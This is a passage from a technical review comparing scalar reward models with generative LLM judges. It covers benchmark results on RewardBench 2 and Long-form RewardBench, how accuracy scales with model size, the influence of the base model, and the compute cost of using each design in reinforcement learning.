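| Ties | 81.2 | 86.2 | 90.1 | 81.1 | 83.7 |
| **Average** | **84.1** | **76.5** | **82.1** | **79.5** | **76.5** |

Skywork-Reward-V2 leads Gemini 2.5 Pro by 4.6 points on average. Focus accounts for 3.0 of those points and Safety for 1.4. Gemini's 12-point lead in maths roughly cancels its deficits in Factuality and Precise Instruction Following.

The maths lead is about three standard errors. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash also did well, with 85.2, but Claude Opus 4 scored slightly below Skywork-Reward-V2. The Gemini 2.5 models reason at length by default, whereas Claude Opus 4 does so only if the user turns this on, which may explain the difference.

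In Precise Instruction Following and Factuality, neither prompted models nor trained scalar models score consistently higher. INF-ORM and Claude Opus 4 have the same score in Precise Instruction Following, and Skywork-Reward-V2 leads Gemini by seven of the 160 items. In Factuality, Claude Opus 4 scores almost nine points higher than INF-ORM.

A prompted judge's Factuality score also depends heavily on what the judge is asked to do. Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped select the items in that category by picking the most accurate answer, but it scored only 73.3 when Malik and colleagues later tested it on those items with the benchmark's general judging prompts.

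Both scalar models beat both prompted judges only in Safety and Focus, and even there the pattern does not hold for every model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 92.1 in Focus, above INF-ORM. A 70-billion-parameter scalar model that Malik and colleagues trained themselves scored 88.4 in Safety and 86.5 in Focus, about the same as Claude Opus 4. LMUnit, a generative judge, comes within two points of Skywork-Reward-V2 in Focus. Training seems to matter more for these two categories than the form of the output.

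### Which gaps had closed by 2026

In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) tested newer models on every category except Ties. Their judges gave a short explanation and then rated one answer at a time from 1 to 10, with the models' long reasoning switched off. They used either one rating per answer or the average of eight. In some runs, they added a sentence to the prompt about what matters in the category, and they fixed the wording before collecting any data. For maths, for example, they told the judge to focus on valid reasoning, correct steps and an accurate final answer.

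| Judge | Factuality | Precise Instruction Following | Maths | Safety | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, one rating | 76.4 | 34.0 | 61.2 | 87.3 | 70.1 |
| GPT-5.4, eight ratings | 86.7 | 44.7 | 74.9 | 92.1 | 81.8 |
| GPT-5.4, eight ratings, added sentence | 89.1 | 48.8 | 79.2 | 93.2 | 82.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, eight ratings | 84.7 | 52.9 | 89.0 | 88.0 | 83.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, eight ratings, added sentence | 87.1 | 59.6 | 75.3 | 91.9 | 82.8 |
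| Claude Haiku 4.5, eight ratings | 82.5 | 64.4 | 90.2 | 94.4 | 83.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, eight ratings, added sentence | 86.1 | 68.1 | 89.6 | 94.0 | 82.2 |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B* | *84.6* | *66.3* | *77.6* | *96.7* | *98.4* |

With eight ratings and the added sentence, all three judges pass Skywork-Reward-V2 in Factuality. The gap in Safety shrinks to between three and five points. In Precise Instruction Following, only Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three, catches up. In Focus, every judge stays at least 15 points behind.

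These scores would be somewhat higher under the benchmark's own rules, because Lail and Markham counted every tie for first place as an error. With one rating, GPT-5.4 produced such a tie on 20.4 per cent of items. The benchmark gives half a point for a two-way tie, which could have added up to ten points to GPT-5.4's score. With eight ratings, ties fell to 4.5 per cent of items, so much of the gain from repeated rating probably comes from breaking ties. The results also depend on the prompt's wording. The sentence about mathematical reasoning helped GPT-5.4 but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's maths score by almost 14 points.

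Claude Haiku 4.5, the best of these judges, nearly matches the scalar model Skywork-Reward-V2 if the five categories count equally, averaging 84.0 against 84.7. If every item counts equally, as in Lail and Markham's totals, Haiku scores 85.8 against about 89. The gap is wider because Focus is the largest category.

Judges that see all four answers at once can also err because of the order in which the answers appear. In *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 300 Factuality items, using a prompt about factual reliability. With the answers in a single order, the judges scored 86.0 and 86.3 per cent. Combining scores from seven different orders raised accuracy to 91.3 and 89.7 per cent. Repeating the same order seven times gave no reliable gain, so the improvement came from averaging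 out the effect of position. The final figures also average three runs, for a total of 21 calls per item. The evidence is firmer for GPT-5.4, which gained 21 items and lost 5, than for Claude, which gained 17 and lost 7.

### Safety depends on knowing the refusal policy

Each Safety item in RewardBench 2 has one answer that declines the request, at least in part, and three that comply. In one example, a user asks for a detailed guide to building a homemade tattoo gun. The chosen answer refuses because of the health risks, and the other three give instructions. A judge could reasonably prefer a careful guide with advice on hygiene, but that choice would count as wrong. A model that always preferred the least compliant answer would get nearly every Safety item right.

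To avoid contested cases, Malik and colleagues took their rules from CoCoNot, an existing taxonomy of requests that a model should not simply fulfil, left out some of its more debatable categories, and verified every item by hand. The judge still has to guess which requests fall under these rules, while a scalar model can learn a similar distinction from safety data.

Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rubrics*, ran an experiment that helps separate knowledge of the policy from skill. They gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a general-purpose model, 100 labelled items from each category and had it write a page of guidance from them. The model wrote several candidate procedures for judging, kept those that worked best on the 100 items, and added principles drawn from the judges' mistakes. The researchers then added the guidance to the judge's prompt, without changing its weights, and tested it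 on the remaining items. Each cell gives the score before and after adding the guidance.

| Judge | Factuality | Precise Instruction Following | Maths | Safety | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.8 → 59.0 | 26.7 → 40.6 | 57.4 → 62.3 | 71.3 → 90.9 | 74.8 → 85.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.2 → 64.3 | 30.0 → 42.8 | 59.0 → 71.5 | 69.6 → 93.3 | 74.4 → 80.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 69.1 → 84.4 | 45.0 → 76.1 | 70.7 → 84.7 | 68.0 → 96.4 | 88.6 → 92.3 |

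DeepSeek-V4-Flash is the strongest of the three judges in every category except Safety, where it scores lowest without guidance. With guidance, its Safety score matches that of Skywork-Reward-V2, and even the 4-billion-parameter model scores above 90. The judges could evidently tell the answers apart and lacked only the rule for choosing between them. Guidance also improved scores in the other categories, including maths, so it must have given the judges a better procedure as well. The Precise Instruction Following result is based on only 60 test items.

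Judges can't work out the refusal policy by writing their own criteria. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a rubric for each request before judging, its Precise Instruction Following score rose from 45.0 to 56.7, but its Safety score fell from 68.0 to 60.9. Unlike a request to avoid the letter "u", a request for a tattoo gun doesn't include the criterion the judge needs, which is whether the model should refuse.

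Judges that learn from data without safety examples have the same problem. Sun and colleagues built a judge from GPT-OSS-120B and rubrics learned from HelpSteer3, the dataset from which NVIDIA had removed unsafe requests. It scored 81.9 in Precise Instruction Following, compared with 66.3 for the scalar model Skywork-Reward-V2, but only 72.4 in Safety, compared with Skywork's 96.7. They attribute Skywork's lead in Safety to dedicated safety data. Training can also erase a policy that a judge already has. In *VERA* (2026), further training without a safety objective cut a Qwen3-8B judge's Safety score from 81.4 to 50.4.

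The scalar models therefore lead in Safety mostly because they have learned a particular policy. This is still useful to a developer who wants that policy. A developer who wants a different one can rewrite a judge's prompt but would have to retrain a scalar model.

### Focus and the answers to a different question

In one Focus item, the user asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The chosen answer gives both sides. The other three cover the bomb's effect on international relations, its environmental consequences and American public opinion. All four are well written, so a judge that rates each one separately can easily give a high score to an answer that is on a related topic but doesn't address the question.

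A scalar model's scores depend heavily on its training data. Malik and colleagues trained scalar models from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two sets of preference pairs. The best model trained on Skywork's 2024 data scored 92.3 in Focus and 92.0 in Safety. The best model trained on data from the Tulu project scored 76.2 and 86.7, though it did much better in Factuality (75.4 against 62.5). The Tulu labels are GPT-4o's preferences, so this second model had learned from a prompted judge, and its Focus score was no better than those of the prompted judges. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on the Tulu pairs scored even lower, at 63.2.

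A likely reason for the difference is that the Skywork data include OffsetBias, a dataset designed to correct judges' biases. Some of its rejected answers respond to a similar but different instruction, which is almost exactly how Malik and colleagues made the Focus items. Models trained on such pairs have therefore been trained on the kind of comparison that Focus tests, even if its prompts were not in their training data.

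Training of this kind can teach a useful skill, because users do want answers to the question they asked. But it is unclear whether the scalar models check relevance or detect some other trace of how the answers were made. Malik and colleagues checked the method by hand but not every item, so a few rejected answers may suit the original request well. A model that judged only relevance should sometimes prefer those answers, but Skywork-Reward-V2 was wrong on only 8 of the 495 items. Scoring the same answers without the prompt would be a simple test, since a model that depends on relevance should then do little better than chance.

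Missing instructions explain less of the gap in Focus than in Safety. Lail and Markham added a sentence telling the judge to check that the answer directly addresses the query, but this raised GPT-5.4's score by only one point and slightly lowered both Claude models' scores. Yue and colleagues' guidance raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score by 3.7 points but still left it six points behind Skywork-Reward-V2. DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged all four answers together and scored 88.6 without guidance, more than any of Lail and Markham's judges, which rated answers separately. This is only weak evidence that direct comparison helps, because the models also differ.

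### Judges trained to compare two answers

Many trained judges have no published score on RewardBench 2 because they compare only two answers at a time. Hu and colleagues leave the RewardBench 2 column blank for every pairwise model in their comparison, including J1 and RM-R1.

Yue and colleagues instead asked some of these judges to choose directly among the four answers. RRM-32B, which scored 87.7 on RewardBench in the same tests, averaged 60.2 over the five categories. It scored 76.7 in maths, roughly matching Skywork-Reward-V2, but only 55.1 in Safety. The 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 based on Qwen2.5 averaged 47.3. These judges may lack both the refusal policy and practice with four answers, so their scores don't measure the effect of the format alone.

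Hu and colleagues' pointwise judge, CE-RM-4B, scored 74.6 with one evaluation per answer and 76.3 with four. Qwen3-Max, a much larger prompted judge, scored 76.7 when it rated each answer directly. Its score rose to 78.8 when it first wrote criteria for each answer, and to 79.8 when it wrote one set of criteria from the request and applied it to all the answers.

### Long-form RewardBench

Answers in RewardBench 2 are mostly short. *Long-form RewardBench*, by Huang and colleagues, uses answers that average about 3,000 tokens. Its questions cover general question answering, answering from retrieved documents, chat, writing and mathematical reasoning. Each question in the first four categories has one best answer and three worse ones, while each mathematical reasoning question has one correct solution and one incorrect one. The table gives results for prompted judges that chose the best answer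 directly and for two 70-billion-parameter scalar models.

| Model | Question answering | Retrieved documents | Chat | Writing | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (prompted judge) | 58.0 | 70.6 | 80.5 | 78.1 | 78.4 | 74.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 (prompted judge) | 57.1 | 71.9 | 75.4 | 79.4 | 80.1 | 74.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (prompted judge) | 58.0 | 60.4 | 72.5 | 72.2 | 90.2 | 73.6 |
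| GPT-4o (prompted judge) | 46.5 | 59.6 | 59.1 | 56.9 | 73.1 | 60.9 |
| Malik and colleagues' Llama 70B (scalar) | 59.7 | 77.5 | 78.3 | 81.6 | 72.3 | 74.4 |
| INF-ORM-70B (scalar) | 60.2 | 77.0 | 76.4 | 79.7 | 69.2 | 72.7 |

In Huang and colleagues' results, Gemini 2.5 Flash is the only generative judge to score above 90 per cent in Reasoning, and the others score between 70 and 80. Yet they write that generative models exceed 90 while most scalar models reach only about 70. Skywork's 3-billion-parameter scalar model scored 78.7, slightly more than GPT-4.1. The Gemini result again suggests that long reasoning helps more than the generative format itself.

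Outside Reasoning, the 70-billion-parameter scalar models match or beat the prompted judges except in chat, where GPT-4.1 leads. Their lead is largest with retrieved documents. The scalar models may benefit from a preference for longer answers, because the chosen answers in all four of these categories are much longer on average than the rejected ones. In question answering, for example, chosen answers average 1,463 tokens and rejected answers 1,013.

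GPT-4o produced the labels in these categories by scoring each answer against written criteria, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as a check. But when GPT-4o had to pick from four answers, it chose the labelled best one on fewer than half of the question-answering items. As with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Factuality, a model's choices can differ from labels it helped to make when the prompt changes.

The scores listed for Skywork's two newer models may be unreliable. Both models score 86 to 88 in question answering, where no other listed model reaches 62, but only about 57 with retrieved documents. These two columns may be swapped for the Skywork models, and their overall scores also don't match their category scores.

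Prompted judges did far worse when they scored each answer separately. GPT-4.1 fell from 74.6 to 53.1 overall, Gemini 2.5 Flash from 73.6 to 40.8 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 69.2 to 36.7. Judges often gave several answers the same score, and Huang and colleagues counted a tie with the best answer as an error. Trained judges had trouble producing valid responses. RISE-Judge-32B's responses were invalid in 23 per cent of cases when it chose among four answers and 47 per cent when it scored them separately.

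Huang and colleagues also inserted factual errors or harmful statements into answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. GPT-4o detected fewer of them as the answers grew longer, and it was weakest on those in the middle. The 2024 Skywork scalar model was less affected by length but was most accurate when the error came near the end, closest to where the scalar head computes its score. Huang and colleagues then trained both designs on pairs grouped by length. The scalar models' accuracy hardly depended on the length of the training answers, while the generative judges did better after training on longer ones. The judges usually generalised better in the earlier tests on unfamiliar data, so which design generalises better depends on what changes between training and use.

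## How much of the gap comes from model size

Many published comparisons compare a small model of one design with a much larger model of the other. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter scalar model outscored judges with 32 and 70 billion parameters, and NVIDIA's 49-billion-parameter judge beat a 70-billion-parameter scalar model. The larger model doesn't always win, but size could still bias the comparison if one design gains more from it.

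Judges may gain more from model size than Bradley-Terry reward models do, because they depend on their own written reasoning and larger models tend to reason better. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1 gave flawed critiques with 44 per cent of its correct verdicts, compared with 34 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Points gained per doubling

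To compare series that cover different sizes, one can divide the gain in score by the number of times the model doubles in size:

points per doubling = (score of larger model − score of smaller model) / log₂(larger size / smaller size).

RM-R1's Instruct version scores 70.2 on RM-Bench at 7 billion parameters and 79.1 at 32 billion. It gains 8.9 points over log₂(32/7), or 2.19, doublings in size, which is about 4.1 points per doubling. The table applies the same calculation to other series. Hu and colleagues ran the RM-Bench tests of the trained judges RRM, RISE-Judge and CompassJudger2.

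| Series | Design | Benchmark | Sizes (billions) | Scores | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1, Instruct version | Judge | RM-Bench | 7 → 32 | 70.2 → 79.1 | 4.1 |
| RM-R1, DeepSeek version | Judge | RM-Bench | 7 → 32 | 72.4 → 83.9 | 5.2 |
| RRM | Judge | RM-Bench | 7 → 32 | 70.8 → 82.8 | 5.5 |
| J1-Llama | Judge | RM-Bench | 8 → 70 | 73.4 → 82.7 | 3.0 |
| RISE-Judge | Judge | RM-Bench | 7 → 32 | 68.0 → 72.3 | 2.0 |
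| CompassJudger2 | Judge | RM-Bench | 7 → 32 | 71.5 → 73.2 | 0.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 | Scalar | RM-Bench | 1.7 → 8 | 78.7 → 82.6 | 1.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama | Scalar | RM-Bench | 1 → 8 | 76.3 → 92.8 | 5.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 | Scalar | RewardBench 2 | 1.7 → 8 | 68.3 → 78.2 | 4.4 |
| Malik and colleagues, Llama Instruct | Scalar | RewardBench 2 | 8 → 70 | 72.8 → 76.1 | 1.1 |
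| Malik and colleagues, Tulu | Scalar | RewardBench 2 | 8 → 70 | 68.2 → 72.2 | 1.3 |

RM-R1 and J1 gain roughly twice as much accuracy on RM-Bench per doubling of model size as Skywork's Qwen3 models. But the gains vary by more than that difference among generative judges, and also among Bradley-Terry models. CompassJudger2 hardly improves with size, and Skywork's Llama models gain as much per doubling as RRM, the judge that improves most with size.

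The starting score also affects the gain, because a model that already gets most items right has fewer errors left to remove. Skywork's 1.7-billion-parameter model starts at 78.7, close to the score that the 32-billion-parameter Instruct version of RM-R1 reaches. Each doubling in size removes 15 per cent of the remaining errors for RM-R1, 13 per cent for J1 and 9 per cent for Skywork's Qwen3 models, so the judges still gain more from size, but their lead is smaller than when the gain is measured in points.

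Accuracy gains shrink as models grow, so the effect of size depends on which sizes are compared. RM-R1's Instruct version gains 5.9 points from 7 to 14 billion parameters, then 2.5 points per doubling from 14 to 32 billion. Skywork's Qwen3 models gain 2.9 points per doubling from 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters and 1.0 point from 4 to 8 billion.

Changing the benchmark can reverse the comparison. Skywork's Qwen3 models gain slightly more per doubling on RewardBench 2 than RM-R1's Instruct version does on RM-Bench, though less than its DeepSeek version. On the PPE correctness pairs, the Instruct version rises only from 57.9 to 59.3 between 7 and 32 billion parameters, or 0.6 points per doubling. J1 gains 4.4 points per doubling on those pairs but 1.9 on PPE's human votes. Larger judges also gained little on style preferences; in Zhou and Li's tests on RMGAP, a prompted 235-billion-parameter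 Qwen3 model scored only three points more than a 7-billion-parameter judge.

Larger judges may score higher partly because they are more consistent, rather than because they judge better. On JudgeBench, the score of J1's pairwise version rises with model size from 42.0 to 60.0, but that of its pointwise version, which answer order can't affect, rises only from 57.7 to 60.0.

### Which skills improve with size

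The most controlled evidence on scalar models above 8 billion parameters comes from Malik and colleagues, because the two models in each pair in the table share training data and come from the same family of starting models. In both families, the larger model scores higher than the smaller one in the same three categories of RewardBench 2 and lower in the other three.

| Category | Llama Instruct, 8B → 70B | Tulu, 8B → 70B |
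|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 74.3 → 81.3 | 73.3 → 80.8 |
| Maths | 61.7 → 69.9 | 57.9 → 67.8 |
| Ties | 76.4 → 88.3 | 60.6 → 83.1 |
| Precise Instruction Following | 44.4 → 41.9 | 38.8 → 36.9 |
| Safety | 89.6 → 88.4 | 89.8 → 86.9 |
| Focus | 90.7 → 86.5 | 88.9 → 77.8 |

Larger models contain more factual and mathematical knowledge, which may explain the gains in Factuality and Maths. The earlier RewardBench 2 results suggest that Safety and Focus depend more on the training data. The average gain is only 3 to 4 points, but the gains are 7 to 10 points in subjects where knowledge or calculation matters. The true average gain from size may be larger, because Malik and colleagues searched for good training settings mostly on the small models and ran only the best combination on the large ones.

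Chen and colleagues argue that scalar models often gain nothing from size, citing the InternLM2 and first Skywork series, and that RM-R1 follows a scaling law. The evidence for both claims is thin. The two Skywork models differ in base model as well as size, since the smaller is built on Llama with 8 billion parameters and the larger on Gemma with 27 billion. The larger model scores nine points lower on RMB in the RM-R1 paper, but Liu and colleagues at Skywork find that its next version scores almost three points higher than the smaller model's next version on the same benchmark. The scaling law for RM-R1 is a straight line through results for three model sizes.

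Scalar reward models can also improve steadily with size, given suitable training. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports that the validation loss of POLAR, a reward model that outputs scores without written judgments, falls as a power law in the number of parameters. This trend may not carry over to benchmark accuracy.

### The designs at equal size

The next table groups released models by size. Wu and colleagues' Fast-Slow model can answer in one token or reason first, and the table shows its scores when it reasons on every item.

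| Size | Model | Design | Year | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–8B | Skywork-Reward, Llama 8B | Scalar | 2024 | 92.5 | 70.1 |
| | Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | Scalar | 2025 | 93.7 | 82.6 |
| | Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | Scalar | 2025 | 96.4 | 92.8 |
| | RM-R1, Instruct version, 7B | Judge | 2025 | 85.2 | 70.2 |
| | J1-Llama-8B | Judge | 2025 | 85.7 | 73.4 |
| | BR-RM, Qwen3 8B | Judge | 2025 | 91.0 | 85.0 |
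| | Fast-Slow, Qwen3 8B | Judge | 2026 | 91.9 | 88.2 |
| 27–32B | Skywork-Reward, Gemma 27B | Scalar | 2024 | 93.8 | 67.3 |
| | NVIDIA's Bradley-Terry model, Qwen3 32B | Scalar | 2025 | – | 81.9 |
| | RM-R1, Instruct version, 32B | Judge | 2025 | 91.4 | 79.1 |
| | RM-R1, DeepSeek version, 32B | Judge | 2025 | 90.9 | 83.9 |
| | NVIDIA's RLBFF reasoning judge, Qwen3 32B | Judge | 2025 | – | 86.2 |
| 70B | INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Scalar | 2024 | 95.1 | 70.9 |
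| | NVIDIA's Bradley-Terry model, multilingual data | Scalar | 2025 | – | 82.4 |
| | EvalPlanner, Llama 3.3 70B | Judge | 2025 | 93.8 | 82.1 |
| | J1-Llama-70B | Judge | 2025 | 93.3 | 82.7 |

If one compares only RM-R1 with the scalar models of 2024, judges seem to outscore scalar models only at larger sizes. At 7 to 8 billion parameters, RM-R1's Instruct version ties with Skywork's Llama model on RM-Bench and trails it by 7.3 points on RewardBench. At around 30 billion, it leads Skywork's Gemma model by 11.8 points on RM-Bench. But 2.8 of those points come from the Gemma model scoring lower than the smaller Llama model, which is hardly an effect of size.

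Most of the pattern disappears when the scalar models of 2025 are included. On RM-Bench, NVIDIA's 32-billion-parameter scalar model scores 2.8 points higher than RM-R1's Instruct version and 2.0 points lower than its DeepSeek version. At 70 billion parameters, NVIDIA's scalar model and J1 are level. Newer data improved scalar models more than size did. According to Liu and colleagues' figures, their 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model beats INF-ORM, which is about 40 times larger, on five of seven benchmarks.

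Comparing only models built on Qwen3 removes some of the differences between starting models. The best reasoning judge in the table leads the scalar model on RM-Bench by 5.6 points at 8 billion parameters and by 4.3 at 32 billion. There is no sign that the lead grows with size, although the training data differ within each pair. On RewardBench, scalar models score highest at every size.

### The starting model can matter more than size

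Models of similar size can start with very different skills. In Malik and colleagues' runs, a scalar model built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 Instruct scored 71.6 in maths, answering 18 more of the 183 items correctly than the 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the same combined data. It also kept up with the two 70-billion-parameter models built on Llama and Tulu, which scored 69.9 and 67.8. Its lead over the better of them is only three items, well within sampling error.

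A starting model's training matters as well as its family. Malik and colleagues used the same preference data to build scalar models from five versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama. On RewardBench 2, the model built from the untuned base version scored 64.9, those from the three Tulu versions scored between 68.2 and 68.7, and the one from Meta's Instruct version scored 72.8. The 7.9-point spread is more than twice the gain from moving to 70 billion parameters. The Qwen2.5 Instruct scalar model, at 73.3, also scores higher than the one built on the 70-billion-parameter Tulu.

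*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) trains many starting models on the same small dataset and also finds large differences between them. It reports that earlier RLHF and related preference training of the starting models lowered the resulting reward models' scores in RewardBench's Reasoning category.

Another example is Skywork's second series, in which the 8-billion-parameter Llama model averages 85.8 over seven benchmarks and the Qwen3 model of that size 79.3, though both were trained on the same 26 million pairs. That 6.5-point difference is about what the Qwen3 series gains from three doublings in size. Llama has no such advantage at smaller sizes, where its 3-billion-parameter model averages 77.1 and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 77.8. Llama's advantage is specific to the 8-billion-parameter model, so the steep slope of the Llama series in the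 first table is probably not due to size alone. This fits Zhilin Wang's suspicion that Llama 3.1 8B had already been trained on related material, but it doesn't confirm it.

A judge's accuracy also depends on its starting model. On RM-Bench, RM-R1's DeepSeek version beats its Instruct version by 5.4 points at 14 billion parameters and 4.8 at 32 billion. The 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek version scores 81.5, beating even the 32-billion-parameter Instruct version. At 7 billion, the DeepSeek version leads by only 2.2 points on RM-Bench and trails by 11.3 points on RMB.

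### Do small judges still trail?

Jiao and colleagues' BR-RM, with 8 billion parameters, averages 82.6 on RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, more than either 32-billion-parameter version of RM-R1. It is the best counterexample to their own claim that reasoning brings reward models clear gains only beyond 14 billion parameters. BR-RM started from Qwen3, which had already learned to reason, so the apparent threshold may have reflected the starting models and training methods of early 2025.

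CE-RM-4B, the pointwise judge that Hu and colleagues released in January 2026, is a harder test because it is half the size of BR-RM. They first trained it to imitate about 2,200 examples written by the much larger Qwen3-Max. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on about 5,700 pairs from Skywork's public dataset of about 80,000. To select these, they kept the pairs that the untrained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model judged wrongly or inconsistently, then filtered them further.

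For each request, the judge in training writes four sets of criteria and uses each set to evaluate both answers twice. Suppose that under one set the chosen answer scores 7.5 and 6, and the rejected answer 6.5 and 5 (invented numbers). The chosen answer wins three of the four comparisons, so the criteria get a reward of 0.75. Each evaluation also gets its own reward. The one that gave 7.5 gets 1 because it beats both rejected scores, and the one that gave 6 gets 0.5 because it beats only one. Writing more sets of criteria seems to help. Four sets with two evaluations each produced an average score of 77.4, compared with 74.4 for two sets with four evaluations each, even though the amount of writing was similar.

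| Model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | PPE, correctness | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 4B (scalar) | 93.4 | 75.5 | 81.6 | 74.7 | 69.5 | 78.9 |
| CE-RM-4B, one evaluation per answer | 89.0 | 74.6 | 79.8 | 69.7 | 73.7 | 77.4 |
| CE-RM-4B, four evaluations per answer | 90.0 | 76.3 | 83.2 | 75.0 | 76.3 | 80.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B (scalar) | 93.7 | 78.2 | 82.6 | 75.1 | 73.4 | 80.6 |

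With one evaluation per answer, the judge trails the scalar model of its own size by 1.5 points on average and leads only on JudgeBench. With four evaluations, it leads on every benchmark except RewardBench and nearly matches the 8-billion-parameter scalar model. A small judge can therefore compete, but it needs repeated evaluations. This judge also started from a later release of Qwen3-4B than Skywork's model did, and its result isn't typical of small judges. TIR-Judge, another recent series, averages at most 71.7 on these benchmarks at 4 billion parameters and 73.8 at 8 billion.

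Wu and colleagues' work on their Fast-Slow model comes closest to separating the effect of size from that of reasoning. They trained Qwen3 models of two sizes on the same 20,000 pairs to give a one-token verdict, then used reinforcement learning to teach the same models to reason before giving a verdict.

| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, one token | 85.9 | 77.7 | 67.0 |
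| 4B, reasoning | 90.5 | 84.6 | 69.4 |
| 8B, one token | 87.5 | 80.3 | 65.1 |
| 8B, reasoning | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 |

On RM-Bench, doubling the model's size adds 2.6 points without reasoning and 3.6 with it. Reasoning adds more, 6.9 points at the smaller size and 7.9 at the larger, so the smaller model with reasoning beats the larger one without it. On RewardBench, a larger size helps about equally with and without reasoning. Reinforcement learning left the one-token scores almost unchanged, so the extra training can't explain the benefit of reasoning.

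The one-token mode takes both answers as input together, unlike a standard scalar model. Skywork's scalar models built on Qwen3 score 81.6 on RM-Bench at 4 billion parameters and 82.6 at 8 billion. Both scores are higher than the one-token mode's, but the Skywork models were trained on over a thousand times as many pairs. Both models still score below the 4-billion-parameter model with reasoning.

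When Wu and colleagues skipped the one-token training, their 4-billion-parameter judge scored 85.0 on RM-Bench but only 55.1 on JudgeBench, where it often failed to reach a definite verdict. The 8-billion-parameter judge trained the same way scored 70.7 on JudgeBench. Some of the apparent benefit of size may therefore come from reaching a verdict more often rather than from judging better.

### What a clean experiment would hold fixed

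A clean experiment would use one model family at four or five sizes, such as Qwen3 from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. At each size, researchers would train a scalar model, an answer-only judge and a reasoning judge from the same checkpoint on the same pairs, and tune each with equal effort. They would either avoid training on explanations written by a larger model or give the scalar model that larger model's verdicts as labels. DeepSeek's comparison controls many of these factors, but only at 27 billion parameters, and Wu and colleagues cover just two sizes.

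The tests should score single judgments and votes separately. Pointwise judges, which score each response on its own, would avoid the penalty for changing a verdict when the order of responses changes. Accuracy would also be only part of the answer, since *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studies how a judge's size affects the models it helps to train. If one design gained one point more than the other with each doubling in size, the gap between them would change by only about three points from 8 to 70 billion parameters, so researchers would need several training runs at each size to distinguish that change from chance.

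## Cost, and whether higher accuracy helps in training

A scalar model scores an answer in one forward pass. A judge reads the same text and then writes hundreds or thousands of tokens, and voting multiplies that token count by the number of votes. The RLBFF paper, by Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA, gives the time per task as under 0.1 seconds for scalar models and over 10 seconds for judges. Their earlier HelpSteer3 paper calls judges "much less practical" for RLHF for this reason, but still useful for evaluating small samples.

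In that earlier paper, Wang and colleagues get their computation ratio of more than 100 to 1 by counting a scalar score as one written token, which leaves out the work of reading the prompt and answer. Both designs do that reading, and reading a token takes about as much arithmetic as writing one. A judge that reads 2,000 tokens and writes 1,000 therefore does only about 50 per cent more arithmetic than a scalar model of the same size. The judge takes much longer because a processor can read thousands of tokens at once but has to write them one after another. Running many judgments in parallel recovers some of the efficiency.

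Judges also take more computing time to train. NVIDIA's Bradley-Terry model took 30 hours on a machine with eight H100 processors. The RLBFF reasoning judge needed the equivalent of 512 hours on the same machine, although it has fewer than half as many parameters.

### A worked example

Suppose a reinforcement learning run has 170 steps, and at each step the policy (the language model under training) writes four answers to each of 128 prompts. These settings are close to NVIDIA's. The run produces 170 × 128 × 4 = 87,040 answers. Suppose also that a scalar score takes 0.1 seconds and a judgment takes 10 seconds and 1,000 output tokens.

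| Method | Scores or judgments | Time, one after another | Written tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | 87,040 | 2.4 hours | none |
| Judge, each answer once | 87,040 | 10 days | 87 million |
| Judge, each answer with 8 votes | 696,320 | 81 days | 696 million |
| Judge, every pair in both orders | 261,120 | 30 days | 261 million |

In practice, the judgments would run in parallel. With 100 running at once, the ten days in the second row shrink to 2.4 hours. Scoring is also only part of the work, since the policy has to generate answers and update its weights whichever reward model it learns from. In an experiment with 8-billion-parameter models, *RRC* reports that training took 8.2 hours with a scalar model and 10.5 hours with a reasoning judge, only 28 per cent longer on the same hardware budget. The experiment ran eight copies of the judge on eight processors and overlapped scoring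 with the policy's updates.

### Reasoning only on uncertain items

A judge can also write fewer tokens by reasoning only when its quick verdict is in doubt, as Wu and colleagues' Fast-Slow model does. Reasoning on every item helped their 8-billion-parameter model get a net of about 8 more RM-Bench comparisons right in every 100. A perfect selector could match that score by reasoning on only those 8, which would save about 92 per cent of the written tokens.

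A real selector can't identify in advance which verdicts reasoning will change, so it has to rely on the model's confidence. If it sent 30 per cent of the items to the slow mode, the average judgment in the worked example would need about 300 tokens instead of 1,000. Accuracy would depend on how many of the quick verdict's errors fall within that 30 per cent.

A Bradley-Terry model could also give the quick verdict, with pairs going to the judge when the implied probability is near one half. The two answers about Schrödinger's cat that scored 4.48 and 4.47 would go to the judge. But a scalar model that strongly prefers headings and bold type may score a wrong answer far above a correct one, and that pair would not go to the judge. Selective reasoning therefore helps least with confident errors, including some that RM-Bench's hard comparisons are meant to expose.

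### Benchmark scores and results in use

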